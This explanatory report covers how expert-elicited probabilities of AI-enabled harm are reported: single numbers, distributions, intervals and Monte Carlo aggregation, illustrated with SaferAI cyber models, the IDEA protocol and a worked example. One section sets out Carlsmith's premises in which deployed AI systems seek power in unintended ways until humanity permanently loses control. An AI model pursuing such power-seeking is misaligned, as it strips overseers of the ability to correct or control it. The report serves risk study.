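# Reporting expert-elicited AI harm probabilities: single numbers, distributions, intervals and imprecise probabilities

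## How expert judgements become a harm probability

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The companies that build them and the governments that oversee them want to know how likely the systems are to contribute to serious harm, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital or the release of a dangerous pathogen. A quantitative risk model calculates that likelihood from a set of inputs. Few of these harms have happened yet, so past records cannot supply most of the inputs, and analysts ask experts for them. A probability obtained by asking experts for their judgement under a set procedure is called an elicited probability.

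An analyst can report expert judgements as a single number, a probability distribution or a range. The choice of format can determine whether the same judgements put an AI system under or over a safety limit.

### What a risk model contains

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm (the damage that results), and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to the scenario. On these definitions, an AI system's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard. A high score on a coding test is therefore an input to a risk model rather than an estimate of risk, because it doesn't show who would use the skill, against whom,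 or how often they would succeed.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a full recipe, which their organisation, SaferAI, has applied to cyberattacks. Risk in their scheme is a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, the frequency can be split into the number of actors who might try and the number of tries each makes in a year, because AI could raise either one. The probability of success can be split into steps. A ransomware gang, for instance, has to get into a company's network, run its own code there, gain administrator rights and copy the valuable files. If every step is necessary, the probability of the whole sequence is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of passing that step given success at all the earlier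 ones. If the gang has several complete routes to the same goal, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, provided the routes are independent. Multiplying the frequency, the probability of success and the average damage per successful attempt gives the expected damage, for example in dollars per year.

The SaferAI team fills in the model once for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then again for attackers who have an AI system of a given ability. The difference between the two results is the risk the AI adds.

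Murray and colleagues favour breaking an attack into narrow steps because a self-contained question is easier to answer and because the breakdown shows where attackers get stuck. They concede that a chain of narrow questions misses some routes that an expert judging a broad question ("would this group get in?") implicitly allows for. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow step, in which case the product of their answers may not correspond to any coherent attack.

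The SaferAI models also simplify by treating the factors as independent. More criminals would probably attempt an attack that is likely to work, so frequency and probability of success should rise together, but the models do not yet measure that link.

### Why experts supply the numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes expert elicitation as formal methods for extracting and combining expert judgements to produce probabilities and quantify uncertainty. Nuclear engineers have used it for decades. AI risk assessment needs it more in some fields than in others. Panels on cyberattacks can use decades of breach reports and catalogues of software flaws, whereas panels on biological weapons, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), have no comparable attack database and must reason about attacks that have not occurred. Even for cyberattacks,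 past data describe attackers without today's AI, so someone has to judge how much difference AI makes.

Analysts usually know an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, but want to know how often real criminals would succeed. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to imagine a system and tell them the hardest task it can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely a cybercrime group with full access to that system would be to develop a particular type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers are used to relate test scores to the probabilities in the risk model.

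Few people can estimate these probabilities well, because an expert needs to know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. Completing a single risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI and others have therefore tried using language models in place of experts. Some workshop participants worried that this practice is new and lacks empirical validation, though there was strong interest in finding out whether it works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that the proper use and limits of elicitation itself remain underexplored for frontier AI.

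In a small experiment, the SaferAI team tested whether expert review would catch false probabilities. They had estimated a 50% chance that attackers in a ransomware scenario manage to run their code on the victim's machines, with a range from 20% to 90% and a warning that the source material was weak. They then altered three of the scenario's twelve probabilities, raising this one to 85%, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent everything to a cybersecurity expert. He called the altered figures "probably a little high" and proposed 60%, with a range from 40% to 80%. He also objected to the other two alterations. The team took this as a sign that the review process works, at least in cyber. However, they used only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false, and his best guess still differed from their original by ten percentage points.

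### The IDEA procedure

The SaferAI team collects expert judgements using the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). IDEA descends from the Delphi method of the 1960s, whose core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. IDEA grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. The fullest manual is *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote for conservation scientists.

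The four stages run as follows.

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. The guide recommends 10 to 20 participants and as much diversity as possible, since age, publications and reputation turn out to be poor predictors of who judges well.
- **Discuss.** The organisers show everybody's answers side by side under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to clear up misread questions and share evidence, and nobody has to agree.
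- **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, privately.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers by a formula, most often a plain average.

In both rounds the expert answers four questions about each quantity, here in the SaferAI team's version, slightly shortened:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
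4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range captures the true value?

The questions ask for the lowest and highest values before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it, meaning that their later answers stay too close to the first number. Naming the lowest value first makes experts think about what could make the value low, and naming the highest value next makes them do the same for the high end. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage uninformative limits such as 0% and 100%. The confidence question comes last because it concerns the range the expert has already given. Its minimum is 50% because anyone less than 50% sure believes the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which is rarely what experts mean.

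The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues introduced the format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010) and compared it with a three-question version in which the organisers fix the confidence level in advance. In their studies with epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. This was a clear improvement on earlier work, but the ranges were still too narrow. The advantage over three questions was moderate and imprecisely measured (0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18). The comparison did not test the order of the questions.

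Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organisers must put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. Following the guide, they stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion. With a best guess B, a lowest value L, a stated confidence C and a target level S, the new lower end is B − (B − L) × S/C, and the upper end follows the same rule. For example, if an expert gives a lowest value of 20%, a best guess of 40% and a highest value of 60%, with 60% confidence, the range at an 80% level becomes roughly 13% to 67%. Experts who think the adjusted range misstates their view can change it in the second round.

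An example in the guide shows why the experts hold a discussion. They were estimating the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral predator, on one reef. In the first round all but one put it at 0.5 or below, but the remaining expert's very high answer raised the group average to 10.16. After the discussion three experts revised their figures and the average fell to 0.32. The later survey found 0.14.

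*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the whole procedure on 14 questions of this kind about the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight random groups. It scored accuracy, the distance between the best guess and the truth, and calibration, the share of ranges that contained the truth. Pooled group judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved the results. This is good evidence for the procedure where answers can soon be checked against monitoring data. It applies to AI harms only by analogy, because nobody can score a panel on the yearly chance of an event that may not happen for centuries.

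Two details of the procedure affect how a harm probability can later be reported. The guide doesn't define "best guess", so an expert may mean the most likely value, the median or the mean; Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value. The guide also drops the fourth question, about confidence, when the quantity is the chance of a single event, because it is hard to say how confident you are in your own degree of belief. The SaferAI questions keep it. Their step probabilities are success rates over many varied attempts, so each has a true value that an expert's range can contain or miss.

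### Kinds of uncertainty, and thresholds

Risk analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, the variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge. If a panel cannot tell whether a gang's average success rate against small firms is 20% or 60%, that uncertainty is epistemic, and better data would narrow the range. Even if the panel knew the rate was exactly 40%, it could not say whether the next attempt would succeed, and that uncertainty is aleatory. Murray and colleagues ask only for epistemic ranges around an average, and they warn that their models probably understate the total risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage.

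For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues trace epistemic uncertainty to scarce historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers make them. Developers use an optimisation process to fit a system's internal parts to data rather than designing each part, so even they lack a blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI is a more severe case because even the list is incomplete. The paper contrasts this with a new drug that may damage the liver, where doctors know what the injury looks like and need only find out how often it occurs. For a biological weapon designed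 with AI help, it is unclear what the weapon would be, how anyone would deploy it, or how large the losses would be.

Estimates affect decisions when someone compares them with a risk threshold, a stated limit on estimated risk above which further safeguards or a decision not to proceed are required. In a well-known example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 aircraft years. A threshold gives little guidance unless the rule also states which feature of an uncertain estimate must stay below it.

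### The forms a report can take

A point estimate is a single number, usually the mode (the most likely value), the median (the value with equal chances on either side) or the mean (the probability-weighted average). A distribution over a probability is a curve showing how plausible each possible value of that probability or frequency is. A credible interval summarises such a curve as a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, none preferred to the others. For a single event, it is given by a lower and an upper value.

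Experts can also give a distribution over the size of a harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts spread their probability across levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of a list of AI risks over five years. This differs from a distribution over a probability, which covers the possible values of that probability and so shows how unsure the experts are about it.

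The main argument for reporting distributions, intervals or imprecise probabilities is that a single number can give false precision, meaning it is more exact than the evidence supports. The argument for a single number is that decision-makers can easily compare it with a threshold, which is also a single number.

### A running example

The example below uses an invented attack to compare the formats on the same inputs. Its figures do not come from any study or describe any real AI system. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the size of the harm and counts any successful attack as an event of the kind the threshold is meant to limit.

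| Factor | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.378 |
| Probability that step one succeeds | 0.02 | 0.0756 |
| Probability that step two succeeds, given step one | 0.05 | 0.189 |

The 95th percentile, which the true figure has a 95% chance of falling below, is 3.78 times the median for every factor. The median of 0.1 attempts a year means that the experts, taken together, think the true rate is equally likely to be above or below one attempt per decade.

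Each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The true value is therefore as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. On an ordinary scale, the curve has a long tail of high values. The median and the 95th percentile determine the whole curve. The 5th percentile is the median divided by 3.78, and the natural logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of about 0.81.

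A lognormal curve has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. With medians as low as these, the error is negligible, because even for step two, the more probable of the steps, the curve puts only about one chance in ten thousand on values above 1. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by using beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1.

The factors are also independent, so learning that attempts are more frequent than expected would not change the estimated chance of passing either step. For real attackers, as noted above, the frequency of attempts and the chance of passing each step are probably related.

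The threshold is 2 successful attacks in 10,000 years, or 0.0002 a year. At rates this low, the expected number of successful attacks in a year and the probability of at least one are nearly equal, so either can be compared with the threshold.

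## Single numbers: which number is reported and what it leaves out

An analyst who reports one number for the running example has to choose which one, such as the mode, median or mean. These three are equal when the probability distribution is symmetrical around one peak. But each factor in the running example has a long tail of high values, so its mode is below its median and its mean is above it. Multiplying the factors widens the gaps between the three.

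### Three answers from the same judgements

For a lognormal curve, the median and s, the standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm, determine the other two numbers:

mode = median × e^(−s²)

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

With s at about 0.81, each mode is 0.52 times the median and each mean is 1.39 times the median.

| Factor | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.139 |
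| Probability that step one succeeds | 0.0104 | 0.02 | 0.0277 |
| Probability that step two succeeds, given step one | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.0693 |
| Product: successful attacks per year | 0.000014 | 0.0001 | 0.00027 |

The product of the modes is 0.14 successful attacks per 10,000 years, the product of the medians is 1, and the product of the means is 2.7. The highest figure is 19 times the lowest. The threshold is 2 per 10,000 years, so the system exceeds it if the analyst reports the product of the means, but not if they report the product of the medians or the modes.

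The mean is highest because each possible value affects it in proportion to that value's size. If the values in the top 5% of the curve were ten times larger, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise a lot. About 76% of the probability in the curve for the whole scenario lies below the mean, so the panel thinks the true rate is probably lower than the mean.

### Why multiplying best guesses goes wrong

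Experts who are asked for a "best guess" probably give the mode. To give the mean, they would have to weigh every possible value by its plausibility, including the extremes, and few people can do that in their heads. An analyst who multiplies best guesses is therefore probably multiplying modes.

Multiplying the modes of the steps' success rates does not generally give the mode of the overall success rate. Suppose the success rate of one step in an attack is either 10%, with probability 0.6, or 90%, with probability 0.4. The mode is 10%, so multiplying the modes of two independent steps of this kind gives 1%. But the overall rate is 1% only if both steps have a 10% rate, which has probability 0.36. It is 9% if one step has a 10% rate and the other a 90% rate, which has probability 0.48. The mode of the overall rate is therefore 9%, which is also the median.

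The mean of a product equals the product of the means whenever the factors are independent, whatever the shape of their distributions. Here the mean for each step is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42%, so the mean for the pair is 42% × 42%, or about 18%. If the factors tend to rise together, as they probably do for real attackers, the true mean is higher than the product of the means.

Lognormal curves are a special case because their modes and medians do multiply correctly. In the running example, 1.4 in 100,000 is the peak of the curve for the whole scenario, but it is still a poor summary. The panel gives a 79% chance that the true value of a single factor is above its mode, and a 92% chance that the product of all three is above its mode. The curve is tallest at such a low value because the low values are crowded into a narrow stretch of the scale, even though together they are unlikely. Every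 extra factor makes the mode a worse summary, so an analyst who splits an attack into more steps and multiplies the modes gets a lower estimate partly because of the splitting.

The gap between mode and mean grows with the spread of the curve, which is probably widest for quantities with no upper limit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario. Estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than estimates of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The choice of summary therefore probably matters most for estimates of how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The team fits a curve to each expert's central value and range and combines the curves by simulation, which avoids multiplying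 best guesses. The next section explains this method.

### One person's estimate from a chain of premises

Some published estimates multiply probabilities for one-off events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 humans permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control, destroying humanity's long-term potential. He split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities.

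| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
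| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.051, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to above 10%. Both figures predate today's AI systems and are included here to show how he made the estimate.

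Carlsmith's 5% is a product of conditional probabilities, not of modes. Each is his degree of belief that something will happen, given the premises before it, so multiplying them doesn't require assuming independence. The 5% leaves out how unsure he was. In a footnote, he reports that using low or high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations he had in mind. Drawing random values for the premises narrowed the range a little, but he notes that this misses some of the correlations between them.

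Those correlations affect the central figure as well as the range. Suppose, for illustration, that the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how hard it is to control what AI systems aim for. If it is hard, their probabilities are 60%, 85% and 60%. If it is easy, they are 20%, 45% and 20%. If both cases are equally likely, the averages are Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, but the overall probability is 8% instead of 5%. If the third premise is true, control is probably hard, and someone who took that into account would raise the fourth and fifth probabilities to 75% and 54%.

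The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls multiplying the probabilities of many stages without such adjustments the "multiple stage fallacy", and argues that it makes frightening outcomes look improbable. Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many conditions, and that a possible bias in multiplying doesn't show that another method is better. He reworked the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a chain of ways to avoid catastrophe and got about 95% for avoiding it. He thought these checks did little to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

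### Medians and means of a panel

When several people answer, the analyst must also choose how to summarise the group. Suppose five experts put the probability of an event at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The median is 3% and the mean is 11.2%. If the last expert had said 11%, the median would still be 3% and the mean would fall to 5.4%. One careless or extreme answer, like the very high one on the starfish panel, therefore has little effect on the median. The same is true of the answer from a lone expert who has good reason to expect something much worse.

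*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports median probabilities from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents gave the probability that at least one attack by a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, would cause 10 billion dollars or more of damage in 2026. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the NotPetya worm of 2017 did about 10 billion dollars of damage. Respondents answered once assuming that AI would improve no further, and once assuming that AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, after three months of full-time work, to write the powerful break-in code such a worm needs. The median probability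 was roughly three times as high under the second assumption.

That finding is conditional on an AI ability that the authors thought was not yet widely available. It comes from a small panel of 21 people in the first round of the survey and 17 in the second. Only four of those 17 were experts, so the median for their group depends on the middle two answers. The respondents broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk but disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. Because the ratio compares two medians, it doesn't show that a typical respondent tripled their own estimate.

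Each survey respondent estimated expected damage, which is a mean over possible outcomes, and the authors took the median of these estimates. That median rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti warn that single numbers can mislead when experts disagree deeply. They publish wide intervals and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides.

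*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, also uses medians as its headline figures. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports an MIT-led Delphi study in which experts spread their probability for each risk across five levels of harm. The published probability of catastrophe for each risk is the mean probability that the experts put on the top level, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

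If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the average probability for 2025 to 2030 is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average still exceeds 10% for five risks and 5% for all 24. The 24 include harm to AI systems, which the harm scale did not directly cover and which experts found hard to rate.

For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average is 21.5% under the carry-on-as-now scenario, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping: they drew many new panels at random from the experts' answers and recalculated the average each time. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different panel of the same kind, not how much the experts disagreed. A larger panel would have a narrower interval even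 if its members disagreed just as much.

If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated it, an interval of that width implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Answers cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the average suggests many low answers and a minority of very high ones. The median expert therefore probably gave less than 21.5%. The team reports that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe.

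A single average also combines different events. An expert thinking of a million deaths and another thinking of a financial crash could both answer 12%. Readers cannot add the averages to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the team did not ask about them jointly. The team cautions that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. News coverage left out most of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the result for dangerous capabilities as a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk. This appeared under the words "The experts aren't hedging", although each expert had spread probability over several levels of harm.

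If the GovAI survey had used means and the Delphi study had used medians, the worm probabilities would probably have been higher and the catastrophe probabilities lower. Neither choice was a mistake, because the mean suits a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, and the median suits one who worries that a few answers are badly wrong.

### The case for one number

Decision theory offers a good argument for using a single number despite everything it leaves out, based on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. As *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) states the theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions of rationality will choose as if they had assigned a single probability to each uncertain event and were picking the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how much the person values each possible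 outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability.

Experts can be unsure of a rate, such as how often a type of attack succeeds. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) distinguishes a chance, which is a feature of the world, from a personal probability, which expresses what someone believes. A person can be uncertain about a chance and still have one personal probability for the next event. For example, someone who thinks the yearly chance of an attack is either 0.1% or 0.3%, and finds both equally plausible, should put the probability of an attack next year at 0.2%, the mean of the two.

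In "Uncertainty about Probability" (1988), Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, used failures of nuclear power plants to examine which single number should represent a curve showing uncertainty about a probability. He concluded that consistency requires the mean for a single event, and that the median, which some analysts had suggested, is wrong.

In the running example, the choice between the mean, median and mode can change a decision. Suppose a successful attack would cost society 10 billion dollars and a safeguard costing 2 million dollars a year would prevent it entirely. Without the safeguard, the expected annual loss is 10 billion dollars times the mean rate, or 2.7 million dollars, so the safeguard is worth buying. An analyst who used the median would put the loss at 1 million dollars, and one who used the mode would put it at 140,000 dollars, so both would reject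 the safeguard.

A second panel that was certain the rate was exactly 2.7 in 10,000 would also buy the safeguard, for the same reason. Once the mean is known, the width of the curve makes no difference to this choice, even if the decision-maker fears large losses. That fear increases the weight they put on the loss, but the probability still enters the calculation as a mean.

### When the argument holds

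The argument applies only to someone who maximises expected utility. Critics of Savage's conditions include Daniel Ellsberg, who pointed out that reasonable people often prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. For anyone who thinks that preference is rational, this argument gives no reason to reduce an uncertain probability to its mean. A regulator who wants to be confident that the rate lies below a limit is also not maximising expected utility, and needs more than the mean. A later section examines Adam Elga's separate argument for sharp probabilities, which concerns series of bets.

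The decision-maker must also choose once, with no chance to learn more and change course. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) gives the example of a host deciding whether to hold a party outdoors, on the porch or indoors. Sunshine is likely, so the outdoor party has the highest expected value, $80. But if the host might see a better forecast later, the porch is the most flexible choice, because it loses least when the chance of sunshine differs from the original estimate. A cheap test that could reveal the true success rate is worth more to an AI developer when the experts are less sure of that rate.

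The loss also has to be proportional to the rate. It isn't when one uncertain rate governs many events and it matters whether they happen together. Howard showed that the failure of one nuclear plant should raise the probability given to the failure of another plant of the same type, because it is evidence that the shared rate is high. In the running example, a successful attack in the first year would raise the panel's mean about sevenfold, from 2.7 in 10,000 to about 1.9 in 1,000. A panel certain of the original rate would not change its estimate.

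Finally, the single number has to be the mean, and an analyst cannot calculate the mean of a skewed quantity without knowing its spread. If the experts in the running example kept the same medians but doubled every 95th percentile, the product of the medians would still be 1 in 10,000, but the mean would more than triple, to over 9 in 10,000. An analyst who plans to publish only the mean must still ask the experts how high the true values could plausibly be.

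## Full distributions: from an expert's range to a curve for the whole scenario

An analyst can draw a curve from an expert's lowest value, highest value and best guess. Once every factor has a curve, a computer can combine them into a distribution for the whole scenario, and readers can take a mean, a median or an interval from it. The SaferAI team published its version of this method in December 2025.

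### From a range to a curve

The analyst handles one factor at a time. Murray and colleagues treat the expert's best guess as the mode and the ends of the range as percentiles. Which percentiles they are depends on the expert's stated confidence. If an expert is 90% sure the value lies between 20% and 90%, and the remaining doubt splits evenly between the two sides, the 5th percentile is 20% and the 95th is 90%.

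If the factor is a probability, a program fits a beta distribution to these three figures as closely as possible. A beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its mean is α/(α + β), and when both numbers are above 1, its mode is (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). With α = 2 and β = 8, the mean is 20% and the mode is 12.5%. The program can adjust only two numbers to match three figures, so the fit is usually approximate.

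The team uses a PERT distribution for numbers of attackers and sums of money, which have no natural upper limit. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the mode. The program keeps m at the expert's best guess and adjusts a and b until the curve matches the expert's range. If the fitted curve runs from 10 attackers to 200 with a mode of 30, its mean is 55. The team chose these two related curves for simplicity and lists the lognormal among the alternatives for costs.

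### Combining the curves by simulation

Multiplying two curves is harder than multiplying two numbers, because any value of one factor can occur with any value of the other. Monte Carlo simulation gets round this by drawing values at random. In the SaferAI version, the program repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. Draw one value for every factor from that expert's curves, at the level of AI ability under study.
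3. Multiply the values to get an expected loss per year.
4. Record the result.

The recorded results form the distribution for the scenario. Their average estimates the mean, and the value that 95% of them fall below estimates the 95th percentile.

The program takes all the values in a round from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one part of an attack may be pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one expert puts the success rate of each of two steps at 10%, and another puts each at 50%. The first thinks the attack works 1% of the time and the second thinks 25%, so the average is 13%. A program that picked a new expert for each step would sometimes multiply 10% by 50%, a combination that neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 9%.

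The final curve, called a mixture, is the average of the experts' separate curves. If the experts disagree, the mixture is wide and may have several peaks, whereas an average of their best guesses would hide the disagreement. The mean of the mixture is the average of the experts' means.

The curve covers only epistemic uncertainty, so it shows the possible values of the *expected* annual loss. If its 95th percentile is 1 billion dollars, the experts give a 5% chance that losses would average more than 1 billion dollars a year over the long run. The chance of losing more than 1 billion dollars next year is a different quantity. To estimate it, the program would need a second, inner round of draws for the outcomes of individual attacks, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

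### The running example as a curve

The three factors in the running example already have curves that combine the panel's views, so the program draws a value from each and multiplies the three values. One round might produce 0.06 attempts a year, a 5% chance of passing step one and a 4% chance of passing step two, which gives 1.2 successful attacks per 10,000 years.

Because these curves are lognormal, a short calculation gives the exact answer. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up. Each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.81, so the logarithm of the product of all three factors has a standard deviation of about 0.81 × √3, or 1.4. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so it is about e^(1.645 × 1.4), or 10, times the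 median.

The 90% credible interval for the whole scenario therefore runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, or from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 10,000, as before.

Multiplying the three 95th percentiles instead of running the simulation would give 5.4 in 1,000. That is far too high for an upper limit, because three independent factors all fall in their top 5% only once in 8,000 draws.

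### When the factors rise together

The interval above depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. The SaferAI method relaxes this assumption in three ways. Experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has passed the previous one, they estimate every factor for the same level of AI ability, and each round of the simulation uses one expert's answers.

However, the program still draws an expert's factors separately. If small firms' defences are weak, every step is easier, so an expert's uncertainty about those defences should move all the steps together. Instead, the program draws the difficulty of the second step without regard to whether the first was easy or hard. An analyst can fix this by adding a shared cause to the model, such as the attacker's skill, or by using a copula, a formula that joins separate curves and sets how closely they move together. Murray and colleagues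 describe both methods but leave them out of the cyber models for simplicity.

In the running example, dependence between the factors widens the curve and raises the mean. The table shows dependence as the correlation between the logarithms of each pair of factors. A correlation of 0 means the factors are independent, and 1 means they are fully dependent, so if one factor is at its 95th percentile, the others are too.

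| Correlation | Median, attacks per 10,000 years | Mean | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.04 to 26 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.02 to 54 |

With full dependence the mean is about 1.9 in 1,000, seven times the mean under independence. The lognormal curve allows values above 1 for the chance of passing step two, and without them the mean would be about 1.8 in 1,000. The upper end of the interval is now the product of the three 95th percentiles, 5.4 in 1,000, because all three factors reach that level together.

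The median stays at 1 in 10,000 throughout, so a report that gave only the median would not change. Dependence can also lower the mean. If firms tighten their defences when attempts become more frequent, frequency and success rate move in opposite directions, and the mean is below 2.7 in 10,000.

Strong dependence also makes the simulation less reliable, because much of the mean then comes from rare, very high draws. With 5,000 draws, the estimated mean would typically differ from the true mean by 3% or 4% in the independent case and by about 27% in the fully dependent case, so the analyst would need many more draws in the latter.

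### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI applied the method to nine attack scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the expected annual loss in each scenario at three levels of AI ability. At the baseline, attackers get little or no help from AI. The middle level corresponds to the best AI systems of October 2025. At the highest level, which they call saturation, an AI system can solve every task in the two security benchmarks they used.

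The team approached 43 human experts, and the nine who took part estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asking for estimates under each profile.

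The team used the nine people's answers to check whether an expert's range reflects how reliable the expert is. If experts have similar information, one whose best guess is far from the group's should be less sure and give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between how wide their ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group average. A score of 1 means the expert's ranges always widen as the distance grows, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

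The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others hardly adjusted them. The curves depend on these ranges, so part of their spread reflects experts' answering habits rather than evidence. The score does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

The human experts' curve for the ransomware scenario was very skewed. At both the middle and the highest level of AI ability, its mean was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the probability), so more than three-quarters of the probability was below the mean, much as in the running example.

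Simulated experts answered the same questions as the human experts. Their estimates of the success rates for the attack steps were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% off. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The human curves developed longer upper tails as the AI became more capable, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern.

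The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier tasks. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

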